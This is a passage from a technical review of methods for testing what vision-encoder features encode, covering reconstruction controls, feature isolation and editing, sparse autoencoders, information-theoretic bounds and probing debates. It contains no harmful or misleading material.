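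Training the encoder on the test photographs matters less than training the decoder on them. The encoder may produce more detailed features for photographs it was trained on, but the decoder still has to reconstruct images that were not in its own training data. To support a claim about new photographs in general, the researcher should exclude the test set from both models' training data.

Holding out a whole class, such as pandas, is a stricter test, but it leaves fewer training pictures, which could lower the score by itself. When Shirakawa and colleagues held out a group of pictures in their brain study, they compared the results with those from a training set of the same size that still included the group. The difference shows the effect of the missing content.

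Simple shapes are an even more unusual test. The two diffusion methods in that study produced realistic pictures from brain scans of people looking at plain geometric shapes, but the pictures looked very different from the shapes. A researcher can check for the same error by feeding an encoder a drawing of a circle or a cross and reconstructing it from the features. If the decoder draws the shape correctly, its prior for photographs is unlikely to be the reason. A failure is weaker evidence, because both the encoder and the decoder may work poorly on drawings.

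Testing on new combinations of familiar parts is a useful intermediate test. Shirakawa and colleagues describe an early brain-reading study that trained decoders on only 400 random black-and-white patterns, each 10 by 10 squares. The decoders predicted the contrast at each location separately, and their combined predictions could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in the training set.

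A collection of animal head images might contain five kinds of animal, each facing left, right or forwards. The researcher could leave cats facing left, dogs facing right and cows facing forwards out of the training set, which would still include every animal and every direction. If the decoder then draws a left-facing cat correctly, it has obtained the kind of animal and the direction separately from the features. If it draws the cat facing forwards instead, it has probably relied on the cats in its training images.

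### A minimum set of controls

Published studies often leave out controls that take little work. *Seeing Without Seeing* checked ten studies of imagined pictures against its own list of controls. Only one study fully reported a null control, and five partly reported one. None reported how well its generator could reconstruct a picture from the true features, or how much the training and test pictures overlapped.

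A test of whether an encoder's features encode heads should include at least:

- **Held-out photographs:** Keep the test animals out of the decoder's training set. If the claim covers new kinds of animal, hold out a class as well.
- **Null inputs:** Score an average head, and run the decoder on features from another animal of the same class.
- **An untrained encoder:** Train the same decoder on several randomly initialised copies.
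- **A reference autoencoder:** Train an encoder and decoder of the same design to reproduce the images.
- **A covered head:** Run the encoder on the test photographs with the head hidden, and again with an equal area of background hidden.

The null inputs and covered heads need no additional training. A bottleneck curve is worth adding if the decoder is a generative model.

| Outcome | What it suggests |
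|---|---|
| Features from any other photograph score as well | The score comes from the decoder's prior and is no evidence of encoding |
| Only features from the same class score as well | The features give the kind of animal, but the test shows nothing about this head |
| An untrained encoder scores as well or better | The information may be present, but training didn't put it there |
| Training costs less detail in the head than elsewhere | The encoder learned to keep heads in particular |
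| The reference autoencoder can't draw the head either | The decoder is too weak or the features are too few, so the test is inconclusive |
| The reference draws the head but the encoder's features don't allow it | The encoder lost the head, or stored it in a form this decoder can't use |
| A head appears even when the original is covered | The rest of the scene is enough to produce a head |
| The score stops rising at a small bottleneck | A few broad properties and the decoder's prior explain most of it |
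| The score falls sharply on a held-out class, but not in a control of the same size | The decoder relied on familiar classes, so the result applies only to those |
| The right features clearly beat those of the same class, and covering the head removes the advantage | The features contain details of this particular head |

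## Tracing a concept to particular features

A decoder uses the whole layer, so even if it reconstructs the cat's head correctly and passes the controls in the last section, the reconstruction doesn't show which features supplied the details. They may come from ten features or from a pattern spread over all of them. Suppose one feature is the brightness of the cat's head plus that of its body, and another is the brightness of the head minus that of the body. Neither feature alone gives the brightness of the head, but half their sum gives it exactly.

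To narrow down which features encode a concept, researchers can decode only some of the features, or remove those and decode the rest. They can also edit features and check that the concept changes in the decoded image while everything else stays the same.

### Decoding only some of the features

Schneider and Vlachos tried isolation on the last convolutional layer of a VGG classifier, training a new ClaDec decoder for each subset of its neurons. They chose neurons with consecutive numbers, which is equivalent to choosing at random because the numbering is arbitrary.

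In one experiment, each subset contained the next smaller one. The images became blurrier and lost detail as the subsets shrank, and with a single neuron a viewer could only guess the class. In another, the subsets did not overlap and each held 2% of the neurons. For some kinds of clothing, the decoder could draw a recognisable typical item from one such subset, though without the details of the one in the photograph. For others, it drew a faint overlay of several classes, such as sneakers and trousers, which shows that those neurons do not distinguish between those classes.

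Schneider and Vlachos show example images for these subsets but no scores. They point out that neurons in a layer tend to be active together, so a small subset is often enough to reconstruct much of the image. This redundancy is a reason to run the isolation test in both directions.

| Subset alone | All the other features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Head appears | No head | The subset holds the information and the rest does not |
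| Head appears | Head appears | Both hold it, or both hold something that goes with it |
| No head | No head | The information is spread over both |
| No head | Head appears | The subset is not needed, and there is no sign that it holds the head |

The features for head plus body and head minus body belong in the third row.

### Whether to retrain the decoder

A decoder trained on complete features may fail to reconstruct a concept from a subset of them, even if the subset encodes it. Suppose two features both equal the tilt of the head, and the decoder has learned to average them. If the researcher sets one to zero, the decoder draws half the tilt, although the other feature still encodes all of it. A large decoder may do worse, because it was not trained on inputs in which half the features are zero. Replacing the missing features with their average values keeps the input closer to normal,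 but the combination may still be unlike any in the training data.

Training a new decoder for each subset avoids this problem, but the test then measures how much a decoder can learn to reconstruct from the subset, rather than how much a fixed decoder's image depends on it. The retrained decoder may reconstruct things by association, such as a cow from features that encode grass. Random subsets of the same size are a useful baseline. If they do as well as the proposed "head features", the result can't be attributed to the choice of features.

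A compromise that needs less computation would be to train one decoder while hiding a different random part of the features each time. The decoder would learn to work with missing features, so the researcher could use it for every subset.

### Choosing a direction to edit

A concept may also correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes across many features. The weights of a linear probe give one candidate, but the direction that detects a concept is often the wrong one to edit. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain this with a simple model of the features in one patch:

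*x* = *αs* + *βd*.

Here *α* is how strongly the concept is present, *s* is the direction along which the network encodes it, and *βd* is unrelated variation. A good probe has to ignore *d*, so its weights can point in a different direction from *s*.

For example, let *s* = (1, 0) stand for stripes and *d* = (1, 1) for brightness. The weights *w* = (1, −1) measure the stripes perfectly, since *w* · *s* = 1 and *w* · *d* = 0. But adding *w* to the features is the same as adding 2*s* and subtracting *d*. This edit would add stripes and also darken the fur, while adding *s* would change only the stripes.

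If *α* varies independently of the rest, dividing its covariance with the features by its variance gives *s*. The researcher can also find the writing direction from pairs of images that differ only in the concept, because subtracting one image's features from the other's cancels *βd*.

### The colour-swap experiment

Allakhverdov and colleagues, whose comparison of encoders appeared earlier, used such pairs to study how SigLIP2 encodes colour. They took 1,024 photographs from COCO, made a copy of each with the red and blue channels swapped, and ran both versions through the encoder. Each grid cell then gave a pair of lists with 768 features, *f* from the photograph and *f*\* from the copy. They looked for a single matrix *Q*, the same for every cell, that minimises

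Σ ‖*Qf* − *f*\*‖², with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*.

The condition makes *Q* orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect a list of features but cannot stretch it. Finding *Q* under this condition is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem and has a direct solution. Because swapping the channels twice restores the original photograph, they also adjusted *Q* so that applying it twice leaves the features unchanged.

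A matrix with both properties leaves some directions unchanged (eigenvalue 1) and reverses others (eigenvalue −1). The swap likewise leaves a pixel's green value and the sum of its red and blue values unchanged, and reverses the difference between red and blue. If red is 200 and blue is 100, the difference goes from 100 to −100. The directions that *Q* reverses are therefore candidates for where the encoder stores that difference.

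The decoder was trained only on the features of ordinary photographs, none of which were used to fit *Q*, so it could not have learned the edit. On new photographs, Allakhverdov and colleagues compared the image decoded from *Qf* with the image decoded from a photograph whose pixels they had swapped. Both images came from the same decoder, so both contain its blur and distortions.

In the published examples, the two decoded images look almost identical. The decoder's prior probably doesn't explain this, because it favours objects' usual colours and the edit called for unusual ones. A score for the difference between the two images, reported alongside the same score for unedited features, would strengthen the evidence.

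The conditions on *Q* might have imposed this structure on features that don't have it. To check, Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted one matrix that only had to be orthogonal and another by ordinary linear regression, with no conditions. The eigenvalues of both clustered near 1 and −1. Because the regression didn't require this, the clustering is good evidence that the swap acts as a reversal on the features themselves.

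The result doesn't trace colour to a few features, because *Q* can mix all 768. It also concerns a change to the whole image. Allakhverdov and colleagues advise checking that the decoder's distortions are smaller than the object an edit affects. This requirement would be harder to meet for a cat's ear than for a whole photograph.

### Weakening blue and colouring grey photographs

They then repeated the procedure with copies in which the blue channel was 0.9 times as strong. Applying this change repeatedly removes blue and leaves red and green unchanged. If a matrix *A* does the same to the features, each of its eigenvalues must equal 1 or have a magnitude below 1, because applying *A* *n* times raises each eigenvalue to the power *n*. The fitted matrix had this property.

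The researchers also applied the matrix 4, 8 and 12 times before decoding, which should leave about 66%, 43% and 28% of the blue. The decoded images lost blue as expected. This is a harder test than a single edit because they had fitted the matrix only to one small reduction in blue.

The last test used a matrix fitted to turn the features of grey photographs into those of the colour originals. It worked well for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass, trees and sky. A grey photograph doesn't contain the original colours, so the matrix must have learned which colours usually go with the content that the features encode. For a car, which could be red or blue, a squared-error fit would tend towards an average of the possible colours.

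Colourisation therefore suggests that the features encode grass in a form that a linear map can connect with green. Decoding the unedited features of the grey image would show how much colour the decoder adds without the matrix.

### Steering a concept with a diffusion model

The concept steering in FeatInv, which earlier illustrated the use of repeated draws, is also an edit of this kind. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's features into components, each confined to its own group of directions, plus a remainder. Weakening one component *φ*꜀ then gives the features

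*φ*′ = *φ* − 0.75 · *φ*꜀.

Neukirch and colleagues found three components for the indigo buntings without using labels. One was for the head and breast, one mainly affected the sky and background, and one mainly affected the branches and leaves. The maps of these changes may look cleaner than the changes were, because the researchers scaled each map and hid values below 0.33. Checking whether the rest of the image stayed the same requires the full map.

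Weakening a component worked better than strengthening it. The researchers suspect that strengthening can make the features larger than any the generator was trained on. Mixing the features of two photographs caused a related problem. The generated image usually matched its target features worst when the two were mixed equally, which suggests that an average of two sets of features may not correspond to any natural image. The researchers call for a way to detect features that the generator cannot handle.

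If the head in an image is annotated with a mask, researchers could measure how much the edit changes the reconstruction inside and outside the mask, then repeat the edit along random directions of the same length. Suppose the proposed direction gives a mean squared change of 400 inside the head and 20 outside, while random directions give about 90 and 80. The proposed direction then affects the head selectively. If random directions also gave 400 and 20, the difference would reflect the decoder's greater sensitivity in the head region.

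### Sparse autoencoders rebuild features

Researchers often get candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of features *x* as a list *z* with few active entries and then rebuilds the features:

*z* = *σ*(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)), *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*.

The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offset *b* are learned. The function *σ* sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Each nonzero entry adds its own direction, a column of *W*₂, to the features. For a patch of striped fur, the result might be *b* plus 3 times a "fur" direction and 1.5 times a "stripes" direction.

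The output *x̂* is a list of features, not an image. A small difference between *x* and *x̂* means that the entries account for the encoder's features, but it does not show that any entry stands for something people can name. Seeing an entry's effect in an image requires a separate image decoder.

*Concept-SAE* isolates concepts in this kind of reconstruction. It was trained on labelled facial concepts, such as eyes and beards, with outlines showing where each one appeared, and on unlabelled entries for everything else. When it rebuilt an early layer of ResNet-18 from the facial concepts alone, the error was 1.47 times as large in the background as in the face. For an earlier method that learned each concept without outlines, the ratio was 1.02. The outlines therefore helped to keep the background out of the concepts. However, the method relies on a segmentation program to draw them, and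 it is less suited to concepts without a clear location.

### Checking the entries against annotations

The bird and object pairs of Klotz and colleagues test entries in the opposite direction, by editing the image and watching the features. For the matching that comes first, an entry counts as detecting an attribute in every image where it is active, and the score is

*F*₁ = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses).

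An attribute may be split across several entries, so the program can combine up to three. It picks the best match, sets aside the images that this entry covers, and finds the entry that best matches the rest. It stops early if another entry would not improve the score. These combinations consistently matched the annotations better than single entries did.

The second score, the edit score, is calculated from the edited pairs. Suppose an edit changes the breast from solid to spotted in 100 birds. The entries matched to "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, a net change of 0.35. Those matched to "solid" switch on in 5 and off in 30, a net change of −0.25. The edit score is the net change for "spotted" minus the net change for "solid", which is 0.60 out of a possible 2.

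Klotz and colleagues then checked whether their scores differed between a trained sparse autoencoder and one with random weights. Both used a trained vision encoder, so this test differs from the untrained-encoder control. The matching score was clearly lower for the untrained autoencoder, and the edit score was almost zero. Some established measures failed the check. One, which measures how well the entries preserve the similarities between images, was even higher for the untrained autoencoder. Random weights can preserve these similarities well, so a high value on this measure is evidently no sign that individual entries have a meaning.

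Even the trained versions scored well below linear probes on the encoder's full output, so much of the attribute information was present but not isolated in a few entries. For pairs with removed objects, the matching and edit scores were almost unrelated when the program combined entries.

### Concepts that come apart

The autoencoders in that evaluation worked on one list of features per image, which doesn't show where in the image a concept appears. Autoencoders can work on image patches instead, but Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that standard sparse autoencoders then often split one object among several entries and leave holes in the area each entry covers.

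They attribute this partly to the training loss, which is computed separately for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches, together with their entries, would not change the loss, so training does not favor an entry that covers a whole head over two that each cover scattered pieces.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, uses only the neighbouring patches to predict what a patch shares with its surroundings, then encodes what is left. Its loss encourages the shared part to be similar in neighbouring patches. They tested it on DINOv2 features from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled regions, and compared the best entry for each class with a linear probe. With one common type of sparse autoencoder, the best entries reached 57.5% of the probe's *F*₁, and the spatial version raised this to 65.4%. A measure of how consistently the entries follow the labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

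The spatial version reconstructed the features less accurately, especially their variation over short distances, so a method can reconstruct features better yet produce worse concepts. Losing that fine variation could still matter in a test that includes whiskers.

Fragmentation can also make an isolation test misleading. If a head covers 20 patches, with one entry active on 12 and another on the other 8, removing the first entry leaves part of the head in place. The researcher might conclude that the entry does not encode heads, even though it encodes most of this one.

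### Editing one entry and decoding the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, combine a sparse autoencoder with an image decoder. To change entry *k* in a patch, they scale its activity *z*ₖ by a factor *γ* and add only the resulting difference to the original features:

*h*′ = *h* + (*γ* − 1) · *z*ₖ · *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the entry's direction. Using the autoencoder's full output instead would bring in its reconstruction errors, and these could change the image in ways unrelated to the entry. They edit only the patches where the entry is most active, run the result through the encoder's last layer, and decode it.

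Changing one feature and reconstructing the image can separate properties that usually occur together. The photographs that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature might also have responded to the tail's pose or to flight. Strengthening it made the tail whiter in the reconstruction, which suggests that it encodes the colour.

To measure whether edited images help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model examples for an entry and asked which of two similar new photographs would activate the entry more. On bird photographs with DINOv3 features, the model's accuracy was 73.0% with examples of high and low activity, and 74.8% when it also had the edited images. The edited images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but by at most 1.8 percentage points.

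Gu and colleagues also ran the decoded images back through the encoder. For single patch entries, the target entry changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, when chance would presumably give about 50%. For entries that describe DINOv3's summary of the whole image, the figure was 87.0%. The decoder doesn't receive this summary, so they changed it indirectly by combining the directions of many patch entries that influence it.

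An edit can therefore strikingly change the image without reliably changing the intended entry. Before naming an entry after the change in the image, researchers should run the decoded image through the encoder and check that the entry changed too.

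## What reconstruction quality shows about encoding

A good reconstruction of new photographs sets a lower limit on how much information the features carry. A poor reconstruction doesn't show that information is missing, because the decoder may have failed to recover it. Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the network learned the concept or uses it, since the original pixels would also allow a perfect reconstruction.

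### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an image *x* and its features *h*,

*I*(*x*; *h*) = *U*(*x*) − *U*(*x* | *h*).

*U*(*x*) is the entropy of the images, which is the average of −log₂ *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of image *x*. *U*(*x* | *h*) is the average uncertainty about an image that remains when you know its features *h*.

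The two-pixel encoder computes only the absolute difference in brightness between the pixels. Suppose it receives four equally common images: (40, 200), (200, 40), (40, 40) and (200, 200). Identifying one of four images takes two yes-or-no answers, so *U*(*x*) is 2 bits. The feature is 160 for the first two images and 0 for the others. Either value leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the feature carries 1 bit of information about the image.

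### The lower bound that any decoder gives

With real photographs, nobody knows *p*(*x* | *h*), the true probability of each image given the features. A decoder provides an estimate, *q*(*x* | *h*). Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how any such estimate gives a lower bound, a result they credit to Barber and Agakov. If the estimated probabilities are wrong, the actual images are on average more surprising than they would be under the true ones:

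average of −log₂ *q*(*x* | *h*) = *U*(*x* | *h*) + gap.

The gap, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. Solving for *U*(*x* | *h*), substituting it into the definition and dropping the gap gives

*I*(*x*; *h*) ≥ *U*(*x*) − average of −log₂ *q*(*x* | *h*).

This holds for every decoder, and better decoders bring the bound closer to the true value.

An ordinary decoder outputs a single image *D*(*h*), not probabilities. To apply the bound, the researcher can treat each output pixel as the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with variance *s*². The average surprise per pixel is then

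½ log₂(2π*s*²) + MSE / (2*s*² ln 2).

It is lowest when *s*² equals the mean squared error, which gives, for *N* pixel values,

*I*(*x*; *h*) / *N* ≥ *U*(*x*) / *N* − ½ log₂(2πe · MSE).

If the pixels are independent and Gaussian with variance *V*, each has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe*V*) bits, and the bound simplifies to ½ log₂(*V* / MSE). With a variance of 1,600 and an MSE of 400, the bound is ½ log₂ 4 = 1, so the features must carry at least 1 bit per pixel. Reducing the MSE to 100 would raise the minimum to 2 bits.

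### Why real photographs break the assumption

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the photograph has much less entropy than independent pixels with the same variance. In an extreme case, every image is a uniform grey and only its brightness varies, again with a variance of 1,600. Reaching an error of 400 then takes only 1 bit for the whole image, however many pixels it has. Applying the independent-pixel formula to photographs can therefore greatly overstate the information in the features.

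The correct figure would come from the rate-distortion function, which gives the least mutual information that allows a given average error (Yang and Mandt, 2021, *Towards Empirical Sandwich Bounds on the Rate-Distortion Function*). Nobody has a formula for it that covers photographs. It is easier to estimate from above, because any working compression method shows that a certain number of bits is enough. A test of encoding needs an estimate from below, which requires showing that no method could use fewer bits. Yang and Mandt obtained useful lower estimates mainly for data that vary in only a few ways, and for high-resolution photographs they report an upper estimate.

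Comparing two encoders on the same images avoids this problem because, as Poole and colleagues point out, the unknown entropy is the same for both. If the first encoder's decoder has an error of 400 and the second's has an error of 100, the second encoder's lower bound is 1 bit per pixel higher. The first encoder could still carry more information than the second, in a form that its decoder cannot use.

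The entropy term also accounts for the decoder's prior. If all the test heads look nearly alike, *U*(*x*) is low, and even a tiny reconstruction error is evidence of only a few encoded bits. In practice, comparison with the average-part baseline accounts for this prior.

### The bound for a concept

Yes-or-no concepts are simpler because their entropy is easy to calculate. Suppose half the photographs contain a cat's head, and a person or program looks only at the reconstructions and says which ones do. With an error rate of *e*, the features carry at least

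*U*(*c*) − *b*(*e*), where *b*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

*U*(*c*) is the entropy of the concept, which is 1 bit here. At 90% accuracy, *b*(0.1) is 0.47 bits, so the features carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about whether there is a head.

| Accuracy on a balanced concept | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
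| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

The argument combines Fano's inequality with the data-processing inequality, as *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also does. Fano's inequality links the error rate of the answers to the uncertainty that remains about the concept. Under the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information about the original. The answers come from the reconstruction, which comes from the features, so the features must carry at least as much information about the concept as the answers do.

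The amount of information that a given accuracy guarantees depends on how balanced the concept is. If 90% of the photographs contain a head, *U*(*c*) is only 0.47 bits, so an accuracy of 90% guarantees 0 bits.

If a program gives probabilities, the average negative log of the probability it gave the correct answer usually provides a better bound than its accuracy does. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) makes this point about probes. Suppose a program gives its answer a probability of 99% for half the photographs and 81% for the rest, and is right that often in each group. Its overall accuracy of 90% gives a lower bound of 0.53 bits, while its probabilities give one of 0.61 bits.

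Identification tests also give a lower bound, in bits, on the information in the features, without requiring an estimate of the entropy of photographs. Picking the right head from 100 equally likely candidates with 90% accuracy shows that the features carry at least 5.5 bits about which head it was. Such a test can show at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so even a perfect score may greatly understate what the features carry.

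### When the bounds apply

The bounds are averages over new photographs, so the researcher has to measure errors on held-out photographs. A large decoder could memorise random yes-or-no labels for its training photographs and score 100% on them. This would seem to show a full bit of information about labels that have nothing to do with the pictures. On new photographs, the decoder would score about 50%, which corresponds to 0 bits.

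The decoder must also have no information about the test image other than the features. Shu's local derivatives, a mask that outlines the test head, and choosing the best draw by comparing it with the original all break this condition.

Small test sets add uncertainty. If 90 answers out of 100 are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 83%, which guarantees only 0.34 bits of information. Even with a large test set, that information can come from anything that accompanies the concept, such as the grass around a cow.

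### Why a poor reconstruction shows little

A poor score can mean that the features carry little information or that the gap in the bound is large, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. ClaDec's last layer is an example of a large gap, because its reconstructions lost class information that the features still contained.

Features can also encode a concept while discarding most of the image. An encoder that outputs only "cat" or "no cat" encodes that concept perfectly, but no decoder could reconstruct the photograph from its output. If the photograph's 150,528 colour values were independent and Gaussian, that one bit could reduce the squared error by only about 0.001%.

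A good score for the whole image can hide the loss of a small detail. Suppose a notch in a cat's ear covers 30 pixels of a grey image measuring 224 by 224 pixels, and the decoder fills it in, making each of those pixels wrong by 100 levels. That adds only about 6 to the mean squared error. Anyone making a claim about the notch therefore has to look for it in the reconstruction.

Proving that an encoder lost a concept would require an upper limit on the information in its features. Poole and colleagues describe such limits for encoders that add random noise of a known kind to their features, which ordinary vision encoders don't do. It is more direct to look for two images, like (40, 200) and (200, 40), that differ in the concept but have the same features. No decoder could tell them apart. Features of real photographs rarely match exactly, though, and small differences can matter, as AlexNet's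 small class values did for colour.

### Raw pixels contain every visible concept

If carrying information is enough for encoding, a digital photograph already encodes every concept visible in it. The data-processing inequality also means that an encoder's features can't carry more information about cats than the pixels do, so training cannot have added any. The untrained networks that gave better reconstructions than trained ones show the same problem in practice.

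Researchers have debated this objection for probes of language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that finds parts of speech in a model's features shows that the features encode grammar, or has simply learned the task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these labels. Because the labels have no pattern, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

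Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. On features from the language model ELMo, a small neural network identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy and the random labels with 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe did almost as well on parts of speech (97.2%) but much worse on the random labels (71.2%), a selectivity of 26.0 points. Hewitt and Liang recommend selective probes because their success depends more on the features.

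Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's advantage in accuracy may arise because the identity of each word is easier to decode from it.

For image reconstruction, an equivalent control would assign each cat the head of another cat, chosen at random, and train a decoder to draw the assigned head. If the decoder drew the correct heads from new photographs of the same cats, it would have enough capacity to recognise a cat and recall the head assigned to it. Keeping the test animals out of the training set prevents the decoder from doing this in the main test.

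### The argument for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagree with the preference for simple probes. If a probe is meant to estimate mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the features encoding the structure. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

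They then show that, on this view, if no two sentences give the same features, the features carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about the model. They conclude that researchers should define and measure how easy the information is to extract.

Their experiments also show how imperfect real probes are. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same features in every sentence. In theory, BERT's features carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because they also identify the word. The estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish, BERT appeared to carry less information than fastText, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to the difficulty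 of learning from limited data. Small differences between two encoders' reconstruction scores should be interpreted with caution for the same reason.

Other papers also criticise control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective probe tested, but another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that features can't help with a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, so a probe that memorises a lot adds more bits to the total.

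### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that makes ease of extraction measurable. It starts with a set *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information about a concept *c* is

*I*ᵥ(*h* → *c*) = *U*ᵥ(*c*) − *U*ᵥ(*c* | *h*),

where *U*ᵥ(*c* | *h*) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in *V* can achieve with the features, and *U*ᵥ(*c*) is the lowest it can achieve without them. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

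Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as when someone decrypts a file. The four two-pixel images show the same effect. The concept "there is an edge" is true of (40, 200) and (200, 40). A linear classifier can only guess at this from the pixels, because raising the score for a bright left pixel helps with (200, 40) but does equal harm with (200, 200). Given the encoder's feature, which is 160 when there is an edge and 0 otherwise, the classifier is always right. The encoder has increased the linearly usable information about the edge from 0 to 1 bit, while reducing the information about the whole image from 2 bits to 1.

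In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues use this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept that features carry no more information than the input, but conclude that the goal of probing isn't to estimate mutual information. The choice of *V* is a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the property.

They also propose a better way to use a baseline. One probe receives only the baseline, such as the identity of the word, and another receives both the baseline and the features. The difference in performance shows what the features add, even if they lack some information that the baseline provides. The usual method, which subtracts the performance of a baseline-only probe from that of a features-only probe, found 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech in ELMo's two layers. The new method found 0.22 and 0.20, so the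 second layer had kept more information beyond the word's identity than the usual method suggested.

One decoder could reconstruct the image from only the kind of animal, and another from the kind of animal plus the features. If their errors inside the head of a cat are 1,200 and 400, adding the features removes two-thirds of the error left when the decoder receives only the label "cat".

For reconstruction in general, *V* is a set of decoders. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors and a Gaussian of fixed variance, usable information equals the variance explained, which is the squared error of the average image minus that of the predictor. The same subtraction works for larger decoders. Dividing it by the average image's error gives the share of baseline error that the decoder removes, as described in the section on pixel scores. This share doesn't depend on the unknown entropy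 of photographs, but it does depend on the decoder, so a report should describe the decoder's design, size and training set.

Reconstruction is still not a good test of learning, even when it measures usable information. A decoder given the pixels can simply copy them, so the input always scores better than the features. The benefit of training usually shows up when a simpler decoder predicts something narrower than the whole image. For example, linear probes predict object classes much more accurately from DINOv3's last layer than from its first. Reconstruction can help by showing that training preserved heads better than their surroundings.

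### What removing or editing a concept adds

Onoo and colleagues use a definition of representation under which a successful reconstruction is enough to show that features represent a concept. They reconstruct by search because they think it will find any information the features contain about the input. The AlexNet results count against this, since search lost colours that a decoder recovered from the same layers. The definition also leaves out whether the network uses the information, which matters for explaining its decisions.

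In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property by removing information about it from the model's features. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from the features, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always giving the most common answer. They then passed the altered features to the rest of the model and checked how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

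| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word prediction before | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

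Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not hurt word prediction. Removing parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. To check that they hadn't removed too much, they gave the model each property back as a separate input and retrained its last step. This restored word prediction for every property except one, whose removal had taken out 738 directions.

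Huang and Chang report a similar mismatch in their counting transformer, which answers from a summary token, a list of features that collects information from all the patches. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token from another image changed the answer only in the final layers. Copying alone can also mislead. They erased two of the three objects in an image, then restored the remaining object's original features. The answer rose from one to two but never reached three, so those features influenced the count without containing it accurately.

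The same pattern appears in more recent models. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe worked equally well at every layer of the model Chameleon-7B, but changing the features had most of its effect around one early layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) changed the features that a probe for deceptive answers relied on, and concluded that many of them help predict the behaviour but don't cause it.

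A researcher could test whether an animal classifier uses heads by removing the directions that encode the head and measuring the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy fell from 92% to 70%, but only to 91% when random directions were removed, that would be good evidence that the later layers use the head. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a gentler test, in which they shift the features slightly along a concept's direction, measure the change in the probability of a class, and compare it with the effect of random directions. Both tests measure the network's own output, whereas the colour edits in SigLIP2 changed a decoder's image. Those edits show how the features store colour, but not whether anything downstream relies on it.

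Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind or damage other concepts. The altered features may also be unlike those of any real image, so the network may respond unpredictably. Comparing with random directions and restoring the concept reduce these problems but don't remove them. Using several kinds of edit is safer, including replacing a cat's features with those of another real photograph.

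When removing information has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues removed only the information a linear classifier could find, so later layers might still use information stored in other forms. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer than the one they altered.

Reconstruction quality cannot replace these tests. In Wang and Zhu's classifier, the edge drawings were reconstructed worst but influenced the decision most.

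### Which claims reconstruction can support

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does reconstruction supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The features carry information about the image | A lower error on held-out photographs than the average image | Yes |
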